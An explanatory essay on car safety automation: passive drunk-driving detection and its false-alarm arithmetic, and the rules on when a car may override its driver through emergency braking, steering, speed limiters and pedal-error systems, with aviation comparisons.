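In 2023, 12,429 people died in American crashes in which at least one driver was at or above the usual legal blood alcohol limit of 0.08 grams per decilitre. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, puts this at about 30% of all road deaths. Preventing a tenth of these deaths would save more than three times as many lives as NHTSA expects its automatic emergency braking (AEB) standard to save.

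In November 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to require technology in new cars that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits the use of the car. The provision is known as the HALT Act, and its full name honors the Abbas family, five of whom died in 2019 when a driver with almost four times the legal alcohol level hit their car, according to The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*.

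The law allows a system to judge impairment from how the person drives, to measure blood alcohol, or to do both. The two methods can give different results. A sober parent who has slept for only three hours may drive badly enough to seem impaired, while a habitual drinker who is over the limit may drive fairly normally.

Either way, the system has to be passive, meaning it works without the driver doing anything. The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026) stresses that such a system is not an ignition interlock, which makes a driver blow into a tube before the car will start.

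### Breath, touch and cameras

A breath sensor measures alcohol in the driver's breath. It has to separate this from the passengers' breath, or it could stop a sober person from driving drunk friends home. A touch sensor, for example in the start button, shines light into the skin and estimates blood alcohol from the light that comes back. The designer has to make sure that the finger belongs to the driver.

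NHTSA has worked on both sensors since 2008 with the Automotive Coalition for Traffic Safety, a non-profit. Several states have tried breath sensors in their own vehicles, but no production car can passively measure whether the driver's blood alcohol concentration has reached 0.08%.

Many new cars already have cameras that track the driver's eyes and face, which they can combine with other signs, such as weaving in the lane. However, NHTSA found that most of these systems are meant to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness, not drunkenness.

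A camera may also need time to recognise impairment. Euro NCAP allows a system up to ten minutes of driving at 50 km/h or more to do so, and by then the driver may be on a motorway. A breath or touch sensor could in principle detect alcohol before the car moves.

Testing is another obstacle, since an American safety standard needs a test that gives every manufacturer a clear pass or fail. NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, so that testers can repeat the same test exactly. Camera systems would need new test tools.

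### Why most of the drivers it stops could be sober

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 trip in 200 has a drunk driver and that a detector is right 99% of the time for both drunk and sober drivers. In 20,000 trips:

- 100 drivers are drunk, and the detector flags 99 of them
- 19,900 drivers are sober, and the detector flags 199 of them

About two in three of the drivers it flags are sober (199 of 298). As with needless braking, false alarms outnumber correct detections because few drivers are drunk.

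Drunk driving is probably rarer than this. NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion car trips a year in the United States and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving, or about one episode per 1,800 trips. The two estimates come from different years, so the ratio is rough.

| Trips with a drunk driver | How often the detector is right | Sober drivers flagged for each drunk one |
|---|---|---|
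| 1 in 200 (invented) | 99% | 2 |
| 1 in 1,800 | 99% | 18 |
| 1 in 1,800 | 99.9% | 1.8 |

NHTSA warns that even 99.9% accuracy could produce millions or tens of millions of errors a year. This estimate looks too low, since 0.1% of 227 billion is 227 million. NHTSA may have assumed that only some cars would have the technology, as would be true at first. NHTSA knows of no system claimed to come close to 99.9%.

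The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the trade association that is suing over the AEB standard, similarly argued in 2024 that a false positive on 1 trip in 10,000 could affect thousands of sober drivers a day. If every car had the system, it would affect about 62,000 a day. A person who makes three trips a day would experience one mistake every nine years, which many people might tolerate. At 99% accuracy, the same person would experience eleven a year.

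If the system is only for people who are more likely to drive drunk, a larger share of the drivers it flags will be drunk. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky and a leading opponent of the law, prefers interlocks for convicted drunk drivers, according to Reason's *All New Cars Could Have Mandatory Surveillance Tech Unless Congress Stops This* (2026). If these drivers were drunk on 1 in 10 of their attempted trips, another invented figure, then 11 of every 12 drivers flagged by a 99% accurate device would be drunk. NHTSA agrees that interlocks work for this group, but limiting them to convicted drivers would not stop drunk drivers whom the police have never caught.

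### Locking the car, limiting its speed or warning the driver

Locking the car could be justified even though most flagged drivers are sober. By NHTSA's figures, about one person dies for every 10,000 episodes of drunk driving. At that rate, a detector that is right 99.9% of the time would lock out about 18,000 sober drivers for each death it prevented, and one that is right 99% of the time would lock out about 184,000.

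NHTSA puts the cost of a road death at about $14.1 million. At that value, locking the car is worthwhile if a mistaken lockout costs the sober driver less than about $770 on average with the better detector, or $76 with the worse one. Many lockouts would mean only a taxi fare or a missed appointment. Counting injuries would strengthen the case for locking, but the estimate assumes that a drunk driver who is locked out does not find another car.

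An average of this kind also hides people who need to travel urgently. A sober parent who lives 40 kilometres from a hospital might have a child who is struggling to breathe and a car that won't start. The parent has done nothing wrong, and the benefit to other road users is no comfort to them. As in the Andersons' hospital case, the car can't reliably recognise the emergency.

Jalopnik's *Congress Votes Not To Repeal Mandatory Kill Switch* reports Massie's complaint that a driver whose car has shut down has no clear way to get it working again. An emergency button would let the parent drive, but a drunk driver could press it too. It might be better to let a flagged driver blow into a tube to show that they are sober. If that test were also right 99% of the time and its errors were independent of the first test's, only about 2 of the 199 sober drivers in the example would stay locked out,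 along with 98 of the 99 drunk ones. But the errors might not be independent, because alcohol from mouthwash could mislead both sensors.

The law allows a system to limit how a car operates instead of preventing it from starting. A car limited to 50 km/h would still get the child to hospital, though late, and would crash with a quarter of the energy it would have at 100 km/h. But a drunk driver could still kill a pedestrian at that speed, and a car that slow would be dangerous on a motorway.

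A warning barely inconveniences a sober driver, but many drunk drivers will ignore it. Euro NCAP gives no points for interlocks but rewards a measure between a warning and an interlock. When the car classifies a driver as impaired, it must give a collision warning or start emergency braking at least 0.2 seconds earlier than it otherwise would, and it must also do more to keep the car in its lane. The driver can't switch this extra sensitivity off, although it ends if the car finds that the driver is no longer impaired. A sober driver misclassified as impaired might experience a few more false activations but could still make the journey.

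The right response also depends on when the car detects the problem. NHTSA thinks that keeping the car from moving is likely to work if the driver has not yet set off, but that stopping in a traffic lane could have serious unintended consequences.

The danger of stopping in a traffic lane matters much more when the driver is drunk than when the driver is unconscious. If an unconscious driver's car keeps going, it will probably crash, so stopping in the lane is usually less risky. Most drunk drivers get home without killing anyone, so stopping one in the middle lane of a motorway may be more dangerous than helping them drive to the next exit. And if the detector is wrong, the car endangers a sober driver for no reason.

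### Is it a "kill switch"?

Opponents of the law call the technology a kill switch. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, wrote that it would allow the government to control people's cars. Jalopnik points out that this is false, though it criticises the law on other grounds. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* also rejects the rumour that such switches are about to appear.

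But the law does require cars to be able to stop or restrict their drivers, so Chris Swonger, who leads a trade association for distillers, was too reassuring when he told the Associated Press that "there is no switch". Massie objects to this requirement, and told the House that the dashboard would become "your judge, your jury, and your executioner". His example is a mother who swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet, after which her car classifies her as impaired and shuts down.

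The comparison with an executioner is exaggerated. Refusing to start is not a punishment, and is much like a friend taking away a drunk person's keys. A drunk driver has little claim to autonomy here, because other people bear much of the risk and the law already forbids the journey. Massie is right, though, that a sober driver has a strong claim. Unlike a friend, a car may give that driver no chance to show that they are sober.

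Some people object on privacy grounds to a car that monitors them for signs of a crime. Even a perfect detector would not satisfy them, though it would satisfy the carmakers and resolve Massie's snowstorm objection. Robert Strassburger, the president of the Automotive Coalition for Traffic Safety, said in 2022 that the data would never leave the vehicle, and MADD opposes any system that collects, stores or sells it. Neither he nor MADD can guarantee these protections before NHTSA writes the rule, and NHTSA lists privacy and cybersecurity among the problems it must still solve.

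### Where the law stands in late 2026

Congress has kept the law so far. In January 2026 the House of Representatives rejected Massie's attempt to remove its funding by 268 to 164, with 57 Republicans voting against him. In April another Republican, Chip Roy of Texas, tried to add a repeal to a bill on foreign surveillance, according to Reason. CBT News, a trade outlet for car dealers, reported in mid-2026 that a separate repeal bill was still in committee.

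NHTSA was supposed to issue a final rule by November 2024, though the law allows an extension of up to three years, to November 2027. In January 2024 the agency asked the public for information and received more than 3,000 comments. Supporters in Congress, including Dingell and Lujan (2025), have pressed it to act. Its February 2026 report gives no date for a rule, and by late October the agency had not proposed one, according to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), an opinion piece that opposes the law.

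Safety ratings may change cars sooner. IIHS plans to add features that address impaired driving to the criteria for its top award by 2030, and Euro NCAP already gives points for detecting impairment. A carmaker can earn those points if the car warns the driver and makes its emergency systems more sensitive, without locking the driver out.

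## Who should prevail when driver and car pull in different directions?

A driver who is awake can resist an intervention, for example by pressing the accelerator while the car brakes, or by holding the wheel straight while the car steers left. There is no time to work out which is right, so the designer has to decide beforehand whether the driver or the car will prevail.

In most of today's interventions, the driver prevails if they push hard enough for the car to treat the push as deliberate. The rules give the driver less priority when the car has been driving.

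### What a push on a pedal or the wheel means

Drivers who have not seen an obstacle often have a foot on the accelerator. If any pressure on that pedal cancelled the braking, AEB would fail in the cases it is meant for, so UN Regulation 152 requires a more deliberate action, such as flooring the accelerator or steering. The European Union (2012) had already set a similar requirement for lorries and buses. Manufacturers had to let drivers interrupt the braking, but letting them interrupt the warning was optional.

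A driver may floor the accelerator deliberately, to get out of the path of a lorry coming from the side, or by mistake, after panicking and stamping on the wrong pedal. AEB that follows the rule's example releases the brakes in both cases.

Steering raises the same problem. Under UN Regulation 79, a driver must be able to cancel a steering intervention with no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 5 kilograms. Almost any adult can apply that much force, but a startled driver who tenses up can also cancel the intervention by accident.

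A car can also use where the driver is looking to judge whether a push on the wheel is deliberate. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways and similar roads, where the driver may be watching a film on the car's own screen. Under the 2023 text from UNECE, the UN commission responsible for these rules, the driver takes back the steering by pushing the wheel with a certain force for a certain time. The threshold must vary with whether the driver is paying attention, which the car judges from the direction of the eyes or head. The variation is presumably meant to let a light push count when the driver is watching the road, but not when the driver knocks the wheel while reaching for a dropped phone.

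Conflicts over braking are the easiest to resolve. If the car is braking at 4 m/s² and the driver presses the pedal hard enough for 7 m/s², the car can brake at 7. Regulation 157 requires the driver's braking to prevail whenever it is harder than the system's. It permits, but does not require, the accelerator to prevail, and only if the car would still meet the regulation's other requirements. Regulators can treat the pedals differently because braking too much is usually safer than braking too little. Steering has no equivalent rule, because neither left nor right is safer in general.

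### Mixing the two inputs

A car can also combine what the driver does with what the system would do, which engineers call shared control. In its simplest form, the car steers by a weighted average:

steering = *w* × driver's input + (1 − *w*) × system's input

Here *w* is the driver's share, between 0 and 1. Suppose a lorry has stopped ahead, with room to pass on both sides, and the car has to move 2 metres sideways to miss it. The driver steers 2 metres to the left and the system 2 metres to the right. With equal shares the result is

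0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0

and the car drives straight into the lorry. If the driver's share is 0.7, the car moves 0.8 metres to the left and still hits it. Either the driver or the system would have missed the lorry alone.

Averaging works much better when the driver and the system roughly agree, as they do in ordinary lane keeping. If the driver drifts 0.4 metres to the right of the path the system would take, an equal blend leaves the car 0.2 metres off, which hardly matters.

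The driver and the car can also share control through the steering wheel. A motor applies a limited force to the wheel, the driver feels it, and the wheel moves according to the difference between the motor's force and the driver's. If the motor pushes with 20 newtons and the driver pushes back with 30, the wheel turns the driver's way with a net force of 10 newtons. The driver also learns which way the system is steering, which a beep cannot convey. But in an emergency, the push helps only once the driver understands it.

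Blending can also make it easier for the driver to take over again. When the driver switches off automated lane keeping, Regulation 157 lets the car keep correcting the steering with less and less force, so that the driver gets used to steering again. The car must not switch automatically to another mode that continuously steers or controls the speed, presumably because the driver might not realise who was now in control. AEB and stability control must stay on.

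### What the Vienna Convention requires

The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic (the Vienna Convention) requires that drivers always be able to control their vehicles. Taken literally, this rule would prohibit every hard intervention. *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013), a proposal from the international carmakers' association OICA, responded to doubts about whether modern driver assistance was compatible with the rule.

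An amendment to a UN convention, in effect since 23 March 2016, removed most of the doubt about whether a car may take over driving tasks. It may do so if the technology conforms to the UN vehicle regulations, or if the driver can cancel it or switch it off, according to International Diplomat's *UNECE paves the way for automated driving by updating UN international convention*.

Under the Convention, only systems that do not conform to the UN regulations must let the driver override them. The Convention therefore allows hard interventions in principle, but whether a particular one is legal depends on the technical rules for braking, steering or automated driving.

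A later amendment, Article 34bis, covers cars that drive themselves. The Convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and the United Nations memorandum on the amendment describes it as "deeming" an automated system to meet that requirement under certain conditions. Article 34bis does not cover systems that only influence how a person drives, so emergency interventions still come under the 2016 amendment.

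### When the car may ignore the driver

Regulation 157 allows the system to reduce or suppress the effect of any driver input if it has detected an imminent risk of collision "due to this driver input". The rules for emergency braking and steering have no such clause. If a driver looks up from a film at 110 km/h, sees brake lights and wrenches the wheel towards a lorry in the next lane, the system is allowed to keep the car in its lane.

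The clause applies only when the driver's own input creates the danger, so it does not allow the car to overrule a driver whose choice is merely slow or clumsy. It also allows the car to intervene but does not require it to, so two approved cars could respond differently to the same sharp turn of the wheel.

The clause gives no clear answer when both courses end in a crash, because it provides no way to compare the two crashes. In Inagaki's petrol tanker case, a driver who swerves to avoid the tanker would hit a car overtaking in the next lane. If the driver's car had been keeping its own lane, the clause would let it suppress the swerve, but it would then hit the tanker.

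The rules also let the manufacturer decide whether the driver can switch the system off immediately in an emergency. Once the car has begun an emergency manoeuvre, it must continue until the danger has passed or the driver deactivates the system, but another clause lets the car delay deactivation until the danger has passed. If the manufacturer uses this permission, the manoeuvre is a hard intervention for as long as it lasts; otherwise it is soft. The car must record whenever it reduces or suppresses the driver's input, which may help to settle who is to blame after a crash.

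In this mode, a car has more power over its driver than when AEB cuts in, even though the same turn of the wheel would have counted if the driver had taken over a few seconds earlier. The difference is easier to defend given what the driver is likely to know. A person who has been driving for ten minutes has some idea of where the other vehicles are, whereas one who has just looked up from a screen may have none. Part of the case for deferring to the driver is that they may have noticed something the car has not, which is much less likely if they were not watching.

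On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum on vehicle regulations adopted rules for cars that need no driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft, provisionally numbered Regulation 185, on 30 July. It will count as adopted six months later unless more than a fifth of the countries concerned object. China's *ADS* (2025) had proposed changing the draft's provision on "suppression of controls", so that provision was still under negotiation a year before the vote.

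The braking rules may change as well. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 152* lists a French paper from September 2025 on false activations and driver intervention. GRVA's *UN R152* (2026), a proposal before the UN working party on automated vehicles, covers cars in which switching off stability control also switches off AEB. A driver stuck in snow might switch off stability control without thinking about AEB. The proposal would require at least two deliberate actions to switch off AEB this way.

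### How many drivers switch the systems off?

Drivers who don't want the car to intervene can switch the system off beforehand, if the car lets them. In *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024) checked the settings of cars brought in for servicing at ten dealerships near Washington, DC. They counted only systems that keep the driver's last setting when the car restarts, so a system the driver had switched off would still be off.

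| System | Vehicles observed | Switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | 293 | 93% |
| Lane system, either warning or steering | 2,384 | 87% |
| Lane system, with steering or braking to correct a drift | 2,362 | 76% |
| Speed warning, at least visual | 1,214 | 70% |
| Speed warning, audible | 763 | 14% |

The first row covers few vehicles because most manufacturers in the study no longer let drivers switch AEB off permanently. Some of the exceptions have a practical reason. For example, Ford lets owners of its F-150 pickup switch AEB off in case they fit something like a snowplough to the front, and 14% of the F-150s had it off. The 93% rate therefore covers only people who still had a choice, and some of the other 7% may not have objected to automatic braking itself.

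The figure for lane systems has risen a great deal, from 51% in a similar 2016 study. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* says that many drivers used to find the alerts annoying and that carmakers have largely solved the problem. Most brands in the newer study warn drivers by vibrating the steering wheel, and the brands that still use beeps had the highest share of systems switched off.

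Part of the rise comes from which cars were sampled, though. Mazdas and Volvos each made up about a third of the newer sample, and nearly all the Mazdas had their systems on. Use probably did rise, because Cox and colleagues also found increases when they compared Fords, Hondas and Volvos with the earlier figures for the same brands.

Settings differed by brand. Just 35% of the Fords had steering correction on, while another 42% were set only to warn. Many Ford drivers seem to want the car to alert them when they drift but not to steer, although some may have simply kept the default setting.

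The design of the switch also affects how often systems are left on. Lane systems that drivers control through a settings menu were 15% more likely to be on than those with a button, so some of these systems stay on because turning them off is inconvenient. Factory settings probably explain some of the low figure for audible speed warnings too. The manual for one Mazda model gives "off" as the factory setting, and only 2% of the Mazdas had the sound on.

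### The guardian angel experiment

Drivers who leave a system on don't necessarily want it to prevail, and many of these drivers may never have felt their car brake or steer against them in an emergency. The 24 people in the simulator study by Maurer and colleagues had felt this before they gave their opinions. They came from Bosch, the car parts supplier that employed three of the researchers, and from Pforzheim University of Applied Sciences. All but one rated their affinity for technology as high or very high, so they were probably more open to such interventions than the average driver.

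Each participant experienced two overrides. In the first, the participant set off from a stop line just as a police car sped across the junction, and the participant's car braked and steered slightly left to avoid it. In the second, the participant was taking a photograph and writing a message on a phone while driving, and missed the sign for a left turn. The car braked hard at the last possible moment and made the turn by itself. Half the participants heard beeps during the overrides, and the others heard a spoken explanation.

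Afterwards, 23 of the 24 said they would like the crash-avoiding override in their own car. The other participant felt in control of the situation and said the beeping gave the impression of "having done something wrong". Opinions on the route correction were much more mixed. One person liked it because they often get lost, while another complained that it felt like an emergency.

Cameras on the pedals and the wheel recorded what people did during the overrides. Most participants kept pressing the accelerator while the car braked for the police car. They had only just set off, so they probably weren't resisting the override. If any pressure on the accelerator had cancelled it, many of them would have hit the police car, even though nearly all said a few minutes later that they wanted the override.

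During the route correction, people did resist the car by steering against it, braking or accelerating, even though it was taking them where they had set out to go. They had been looking at a phone, and there was no danger in sight when the car suddenly turned left. A driver who sees no reason for a movement is likely to resist it, which is a problem for any intervention that responds to a hazard only the car has detected.

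A spoken explanation helped with some participants, who took their foot off the accelerator as soon as the voice began. Others were unconvinced, and one told the car it was lying. But those who released the pedal also waited longer afterwards, apparently unsure whether they were in charge again. One asked, "may I now drive again?" A car that takes control therefore also needs to show clearly when it has given it back.

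All but one of the participants wanted a warning before the car took over. The researchers had left the warning out on purpose, and in a real emergency there may be no time for one.

At the end, participants answered open questions about autonomy and trust. The researchers judged from the answers that only eight were willing to hand over control in critical situations. Ten said it would depend on the situation, and six wanted to drive without automation. Maurer and colleagues think the contrast with the earlier result suggests that people's opinions about such systems are unsettled.

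That may be true, but the two results also came from very different questions. For the first, people were asked whether they wanted the function they had just tried. For the second, they were asked what makes a system trustworthy and whether they trusted people and technology differently, and the researchers sorted the replies into groups. A person can consistently want a car to brake for a police car they have not seen and be wary of handing over control in "critical situations" of every kind.

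Fourteen participants also said they would stop using the technology if it behaved erratically, and only two said they would carry on. The simulated car never made a mistake, so the experiment does not show how many of the 23 would still want the override after the car had braked unnecessarily. The sample was also small. Even if the 24 participants had been randomly chosen drivers, a result of 23 would be compatible with about one driver in five being opposed to the override.

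### What aviation can and cannot teach

Airliner manufacturers have faced the same conflict for decades and have settled it in different ways. Maurer and colleagues cite Airbus as an example of "hard automation", which can override the human. In normal operation, an Airbus pilot who pulls the sidestick all the way back gets the steepest angle within the computers' safety limits, and the pilot cannot bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees, however hard they push. On the Boeing 777, the controls become heavier as the pilot approaches a limit, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can go past it. Carmakers have much the same choice between locking the steering wheel and stiffening it.

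The Airbus limits depend mainly on the aircraft's own speed and attitude, which it can measure well. When its sensors give conflicting readings, the computers drop some of the limits and leave more to the pilots. A car's stability control relies on similar measurements, but AEB has to identify something outside the car and predict where it will go. A hard limit is easier to justify when it relies on a vehicle's measurements of its own motion than when it relies on that kind of prediction.

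The US Air Force has a closer counterpart to AEB. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares a fighter's path with a map of the terrain and warns the pilot if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If the pilot does not respond, perhaps because a hard turn has made them black out, the system takes control, flies clear and then returns control. Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop it, says the system has reduced what used to be the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots. Overriding the pilot is as easy to justify as overriding an inattentive driver, because hardly any pilot intends to hit the ground. The technical problem is easier in one respect, because the terrain is already mapped and does not move.

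The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when an intervention is wrong and hard to stop. A program called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the sensor reading was false, and the program pushed the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

MCAS was a soft intervention by the definition used for cars, but the pilots' ability to override it did not save anyone. A switch on the control wheel interrupted each push, but the program could start again five seconds later. Another pair of switches cut off the motor completely. The first crew did not know that MCAS existed, so they had to diagnose the fault while the aircraft was diving. The second crew used the cut-off switches, but at that speed they could not turn the tail back by hand.

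Boeing's repair kept the cut-off switches but limited what MCAS could do. The program now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose gets too high, and cannot push harder than the pilots can counteract with the control column. The UN similarly limits emergency steering on unmarked roads to 0.75 metres.

A limit of this kind matters more in a car than in an aircraft. Both crews had several minutes to find the right switch, and pilots train for failures in simulators. A driver has perhaps a second, and may not know which systems the car has. But a mistaken braking intervention usually ends within a few seconds, while MCAS kept reactivating.

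### May a car return control when it predicts a crash?

A self-driving car can also end a conflict by handing control to the person in the driver's seat. In a chapter of *Autonomes Fahren*, a collection on automated driving, Gerdes and Thornton write that every automated vehicle they knew of had an emergency switch, or "big red button", that returns control to the driver. The button implies that the human has the final say.

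Gerdes and Thornton compare this with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot must obey people unless obeying would lead to someone being harmed. By that standard, a car that predicts an injury should not always obey a driver who presses the button. They therefore ask whether a car that predicts a harmful collision can ethically return control to its driver.

There are reasons to favor either the car or the driver. The car can sense in every direction and probably sees better in the dark. The driver can draw on experience to interpret a scene that the car has misread, but may have been doing something else and would have to understand the situation, choose a response and carry it out before the crash.

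Under Regulation 157, a stationary obstacle that first appears at the minimum detection range leaves less than half the time a driver normally gets to respond to a takeover request. After asking the driver to take over, the system normally has to wait at least 10 seconds for a response before it starts to bring the car to a stop. At 130 km/h, the system must detect what is ahead from at least 150 metres away, a distance the car covers in 4.2 seconds. At 60 km/h, the minimum is 46 metres, which the car covers in 2.8 seconds.

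Letting a car hand control to the driver unasked, a few seconds before a crash, is hard to defend. The driver has very little chance to prevent the crash and may get the blame for it. The regulation requires the car to carry out an emergency manoeuvre itself when a collision is imminent, which seems right even if the manoeuvre may fail.

A driver who presses the button is in a different position, because they may have seen that the car is making a mistake. Overriding the driver could stop the only person who understands the danger from avoiding it, but yielding could give control to someone who has panicked. Where the driver is looking is some evidence of which is more likely, though someone staring straight at the road can still panic.

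Gerdes and Thornton think ultimate authority must lie with either the machine or the human. Under the UN rule, the driver normally prevails, and the car may block the driver's input only if it would cause a collision. Because the car determines whether a collision is imminent, a car that uses this permission has ultimate authority in the last second before a crash, even if its prediction is wrong.

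According to Gerdes and Thornton, the answer probably depends on whether society comes to see these vehicles as more capable cars or as robots responsible for their actions. If people expect the car to be responsible, they may have to give it more control, and they would need to know what priorities its designers had programmed into it. One participant in the guardian angel experiment set a similar condition, saying they would trust a system more than other people if it was reliable and its actions were comprehensible.

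## Should a car overrule a driver who is acting on purpose?

A driver doing 60 km/h in a 50 km/h zone usually knows it. They are awake, can see the road, and would be annoyed if the car slowed down. A car that holds them to the limit is overruling a deliberate choice, unlike an emergency brake that acts when the driver isn't paying attention.

But the decision also affects other people. Suppose a child runs into the road 26 metres ahead of a car whose driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². From 50 km/h, the car stops just short of the child. From 60 km/h, the driver has about 9 metres left to brake, and the car hits the child at 41 km/h.

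### Speed assistance that the driver can cancel

Intelligent speed assistance determines the local speed limit and either warns the driver or holds the car to it. A camera reads the signs, and many systems also look up the car's position on a digital map. The European Union has required speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical rules and lets manufacturers choose between warning the driver and controlling the speed.

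If the warning is a sound, it starts after six seconds for a driver slightly over the limit and after three seconds for one who is 30% over. It must stop within five seconds, to avoid annoying the driver. It need not start again while the limit stays the same and the driver stays above it with a foot on the accelerator, so a driver who ignores the first warning can keep speeding without hearing another.

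A system that controls the speed has to act within 1.5 seconds of the car exceeding the limit. It cuts engine power and, in cars and vans, may also brake, but it must not slow the car at more than 3 m/s². The driver can cancel the intervention by pressing the accelerator harder. The system must not require the driver to floor the pedal, so it is easier to cancel than AEB. The driver can also switch the system off until the next start.

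The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit that campaigns for safer roads, considers systems that cut power the most effective kind (*Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*). The Dutch road safety institute SWOV agrees that a system that intervenes works better than one that only advises (*Speed and speed management*). But the European rule allows manufacturers to install a system that only beeps.

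Drivers are lukewarm about speed assistance. FIA Region I, a federation of motoring clubs, reports a survey of over 13,500 club members in seven European countries. Many found speed assistance less reliable, and used it less, than adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. In a German survey of more than 500 lorry drivers, 16% said they turned speed assistance off, compared with 5% for emergency braking and 56% for lane keeping, according to ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026). Drivers' dislike of a system therefore does not depend only on how much freedom it takes from them.

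The European requirement looks secure for now. In December 2025 the Commission proposed freezing safety standards for small electric cars for ten years, but these cars would still have to meet the existing standards. ETSC (2026) opposes the plan.

### Limiters for repeat offenders in the United States

American states instead order much stricter devices for a small number of drivers with bad records. WTOP's *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders* describes a demonstration in which the driver pressed the accelerator all the way down. An alarm sounded, and the car stayed at 25 mph on one street and 45 mph on another.

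The laws differ in whether the driver can ever exceed the limit:

| Place | Who gets the device | Can the driver cancel it? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | everyone who buys a new car | yes, at any time |
| Virginia | drivers whom a court enrols, for example after a conviction for driving over 100 mph | the statute provides no way to |
| Washington State, from 2029 | certain drivers who want a restricted licence after a suspension | yes, three times a month |
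| New York City, if the city sets up a programme | owners of vehicles with 16 school-zone camera violations in 12 months | yes, if traffic conditions make it necessary |

The Virginia entry comes from the Code of Virginia's *Establishment of Intelligent Speed Assistance Program* (2026), which leaves the technical details to regulations. Route Fifty's *Washington to rein in fast drivers with speed limiters* (2025) reports the monthly allowance in Washington State.

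*A Record-Breaking Year* (2026), by Families for Safe Streets, a campaign group of crash survivors and bereaved relatives, counts nine jurisdictions with such laws, up from three before 2026. Governors of both parties signed them. But few of the programmes are running. Virginia started the first statewide one on 1 July 2026, and Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers* (2026) forecast that only Maryland and Washington, DC, would join it by the end of the year.

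New York's statute, New York State Senate's *Installation and operation of intelligent speed assistance devices* (2026), only authorises New York City to create a programme, although *New York mandates ISA for “super-speeders”*, from Global NCAP, which promotes car safety, says that repeat offenders will now have to fit limiters. Streetsblog NYC's *State Lawmakers Pass Gov. Hochul's Stop Super Speeders Proposal* (2026) points out that the law's effect depends on how the city administration carries it out. Families for Safe Streets expects the law to cover about 10,000 drivers a year, more than any of the other state laws.

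For these drivers, the alternative to a limiter is often losing their licence, which restricts them more. A limiter may also work better than a suspension. Mari Leavitt, who sponsored the Washington State law, cites studies showing that about three-quarters of people who lose their licences drive anyway, Fortune reports. Some of these people might also get around a limiter by borrowing a car without one. Virginia forbids this and makes tampering with a limiter a crime, but people who drive while suspended have already broken a similar rule.

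### What the New York fleet trial measured

The best recent American evidence comes from New York City's own vehicles. The city began testing speed limiters in 50 cars in 2022. Streetsblog NYC's *City Workers Drove Slower in Speed Governor Pilot* (2023) reports that drivers cancelled the limiter hundreds of times in four months. Even 900 cancellations would average only about one per car per week, which does not suggest widespread resistance.

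The city then expanded the trial to about 500 vehicles, according to NYC DCAS's *NYC Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation* (2024). ETSC's *New York trial confirms ISA effectiveness* (2024) reports that, across 2.9 million miles of driving, vehicles with a limiter spent 64% less time travelling more than 11 mph above the speed limit.

The city has described the comparison in two ways. Its announcement, NYC DCAS's *DCAS & U.S. DOT Volpe Announce Municipal Speeding Reduction of 64%* (2024), says speeding fell compared with testing before the limiters. ETSC says the comparison was with a control group, and a city safety analyst's slides, *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation* (Landsman, 2024), support this for at least the first part of the analysis. They show 270 vehicles with limiters, each paired with a similar vehicle. In 160 of these pairs, both vehicles had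 the same make, model, year and city agency.

Pairing vehicles from the same agency is a sensible way to account for different kinds of work, but the drivers may still differ. The result also doesn't cover a driver doing 35 mph in a 25 mph zone, because that is within the 11 mph margin. And city employees who know their employer has fitted a limiter are very different from people who drive at 100 mph. A limiter could reduce speeding more among repeat offenders because they speed more to begin with, but they also have more reason to defeat it.

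The trial measured speed, so any reduction in deaths has to be inferred. That inference is reasonable because lower speeds make crashes rarer and less severe. If New York City sets up its programme for repeat offenders, the law requires a first report on the results by July 2028.

Companies can also fit limiters voluntarily. IIHS's *New report provides road map for fleets to roll out anti-speeding tech* (2026) notes that most systems can allow drivers a margin above the limit. A driver who accepts an employer's limiter does so as a condition of using the employer's vehicle, which differs from accepting one in a private car.

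### When the driver presses the wrong pedal

A driver pulling up outside a shop means to brake but presses the accelerator. The car lurches forward, and the driver, who still believes their foot is on the brake, presses harder. The firm push looks deliberate even though the driver is trying to stop.

Drivers rarely mean to press the accelerator hard when the car is stationary or moving slowly and an obstacle is close in front or behind. Systems that guard against pedal mistakes cut the power in this situation, and some also brake.

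UN Regulation 175, which came into force in 2025, sets an international test. The car stands 1 or 1.5 metres from an obstacle and the tester floors the accelerator. The car must avoid the obstacle or hit it at no more than 8 km/h, and at least 30% more slowly than it would without the system. Japan will require the technology in new domestic models of automatic cars from September 2028 and in imported ones a year later.

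A warning would help little at such short range. In one second, a car accelerating from a standstill at 3 m/s² travels 1.5 metres and reaches 11 km/h, while the driver has barely begun to work out what is wrong.

International rules treat flooring the accelerator in opposite ways. Under UN Regulation 152 it can cancel automatic emergency braking, whereas Regulation 175 treats it as a probable mistake. The difference is justified because a driver at 80 km/h may need to accelerate out of danger, while hardly any driver a metre from a wall means to accelerate into it.

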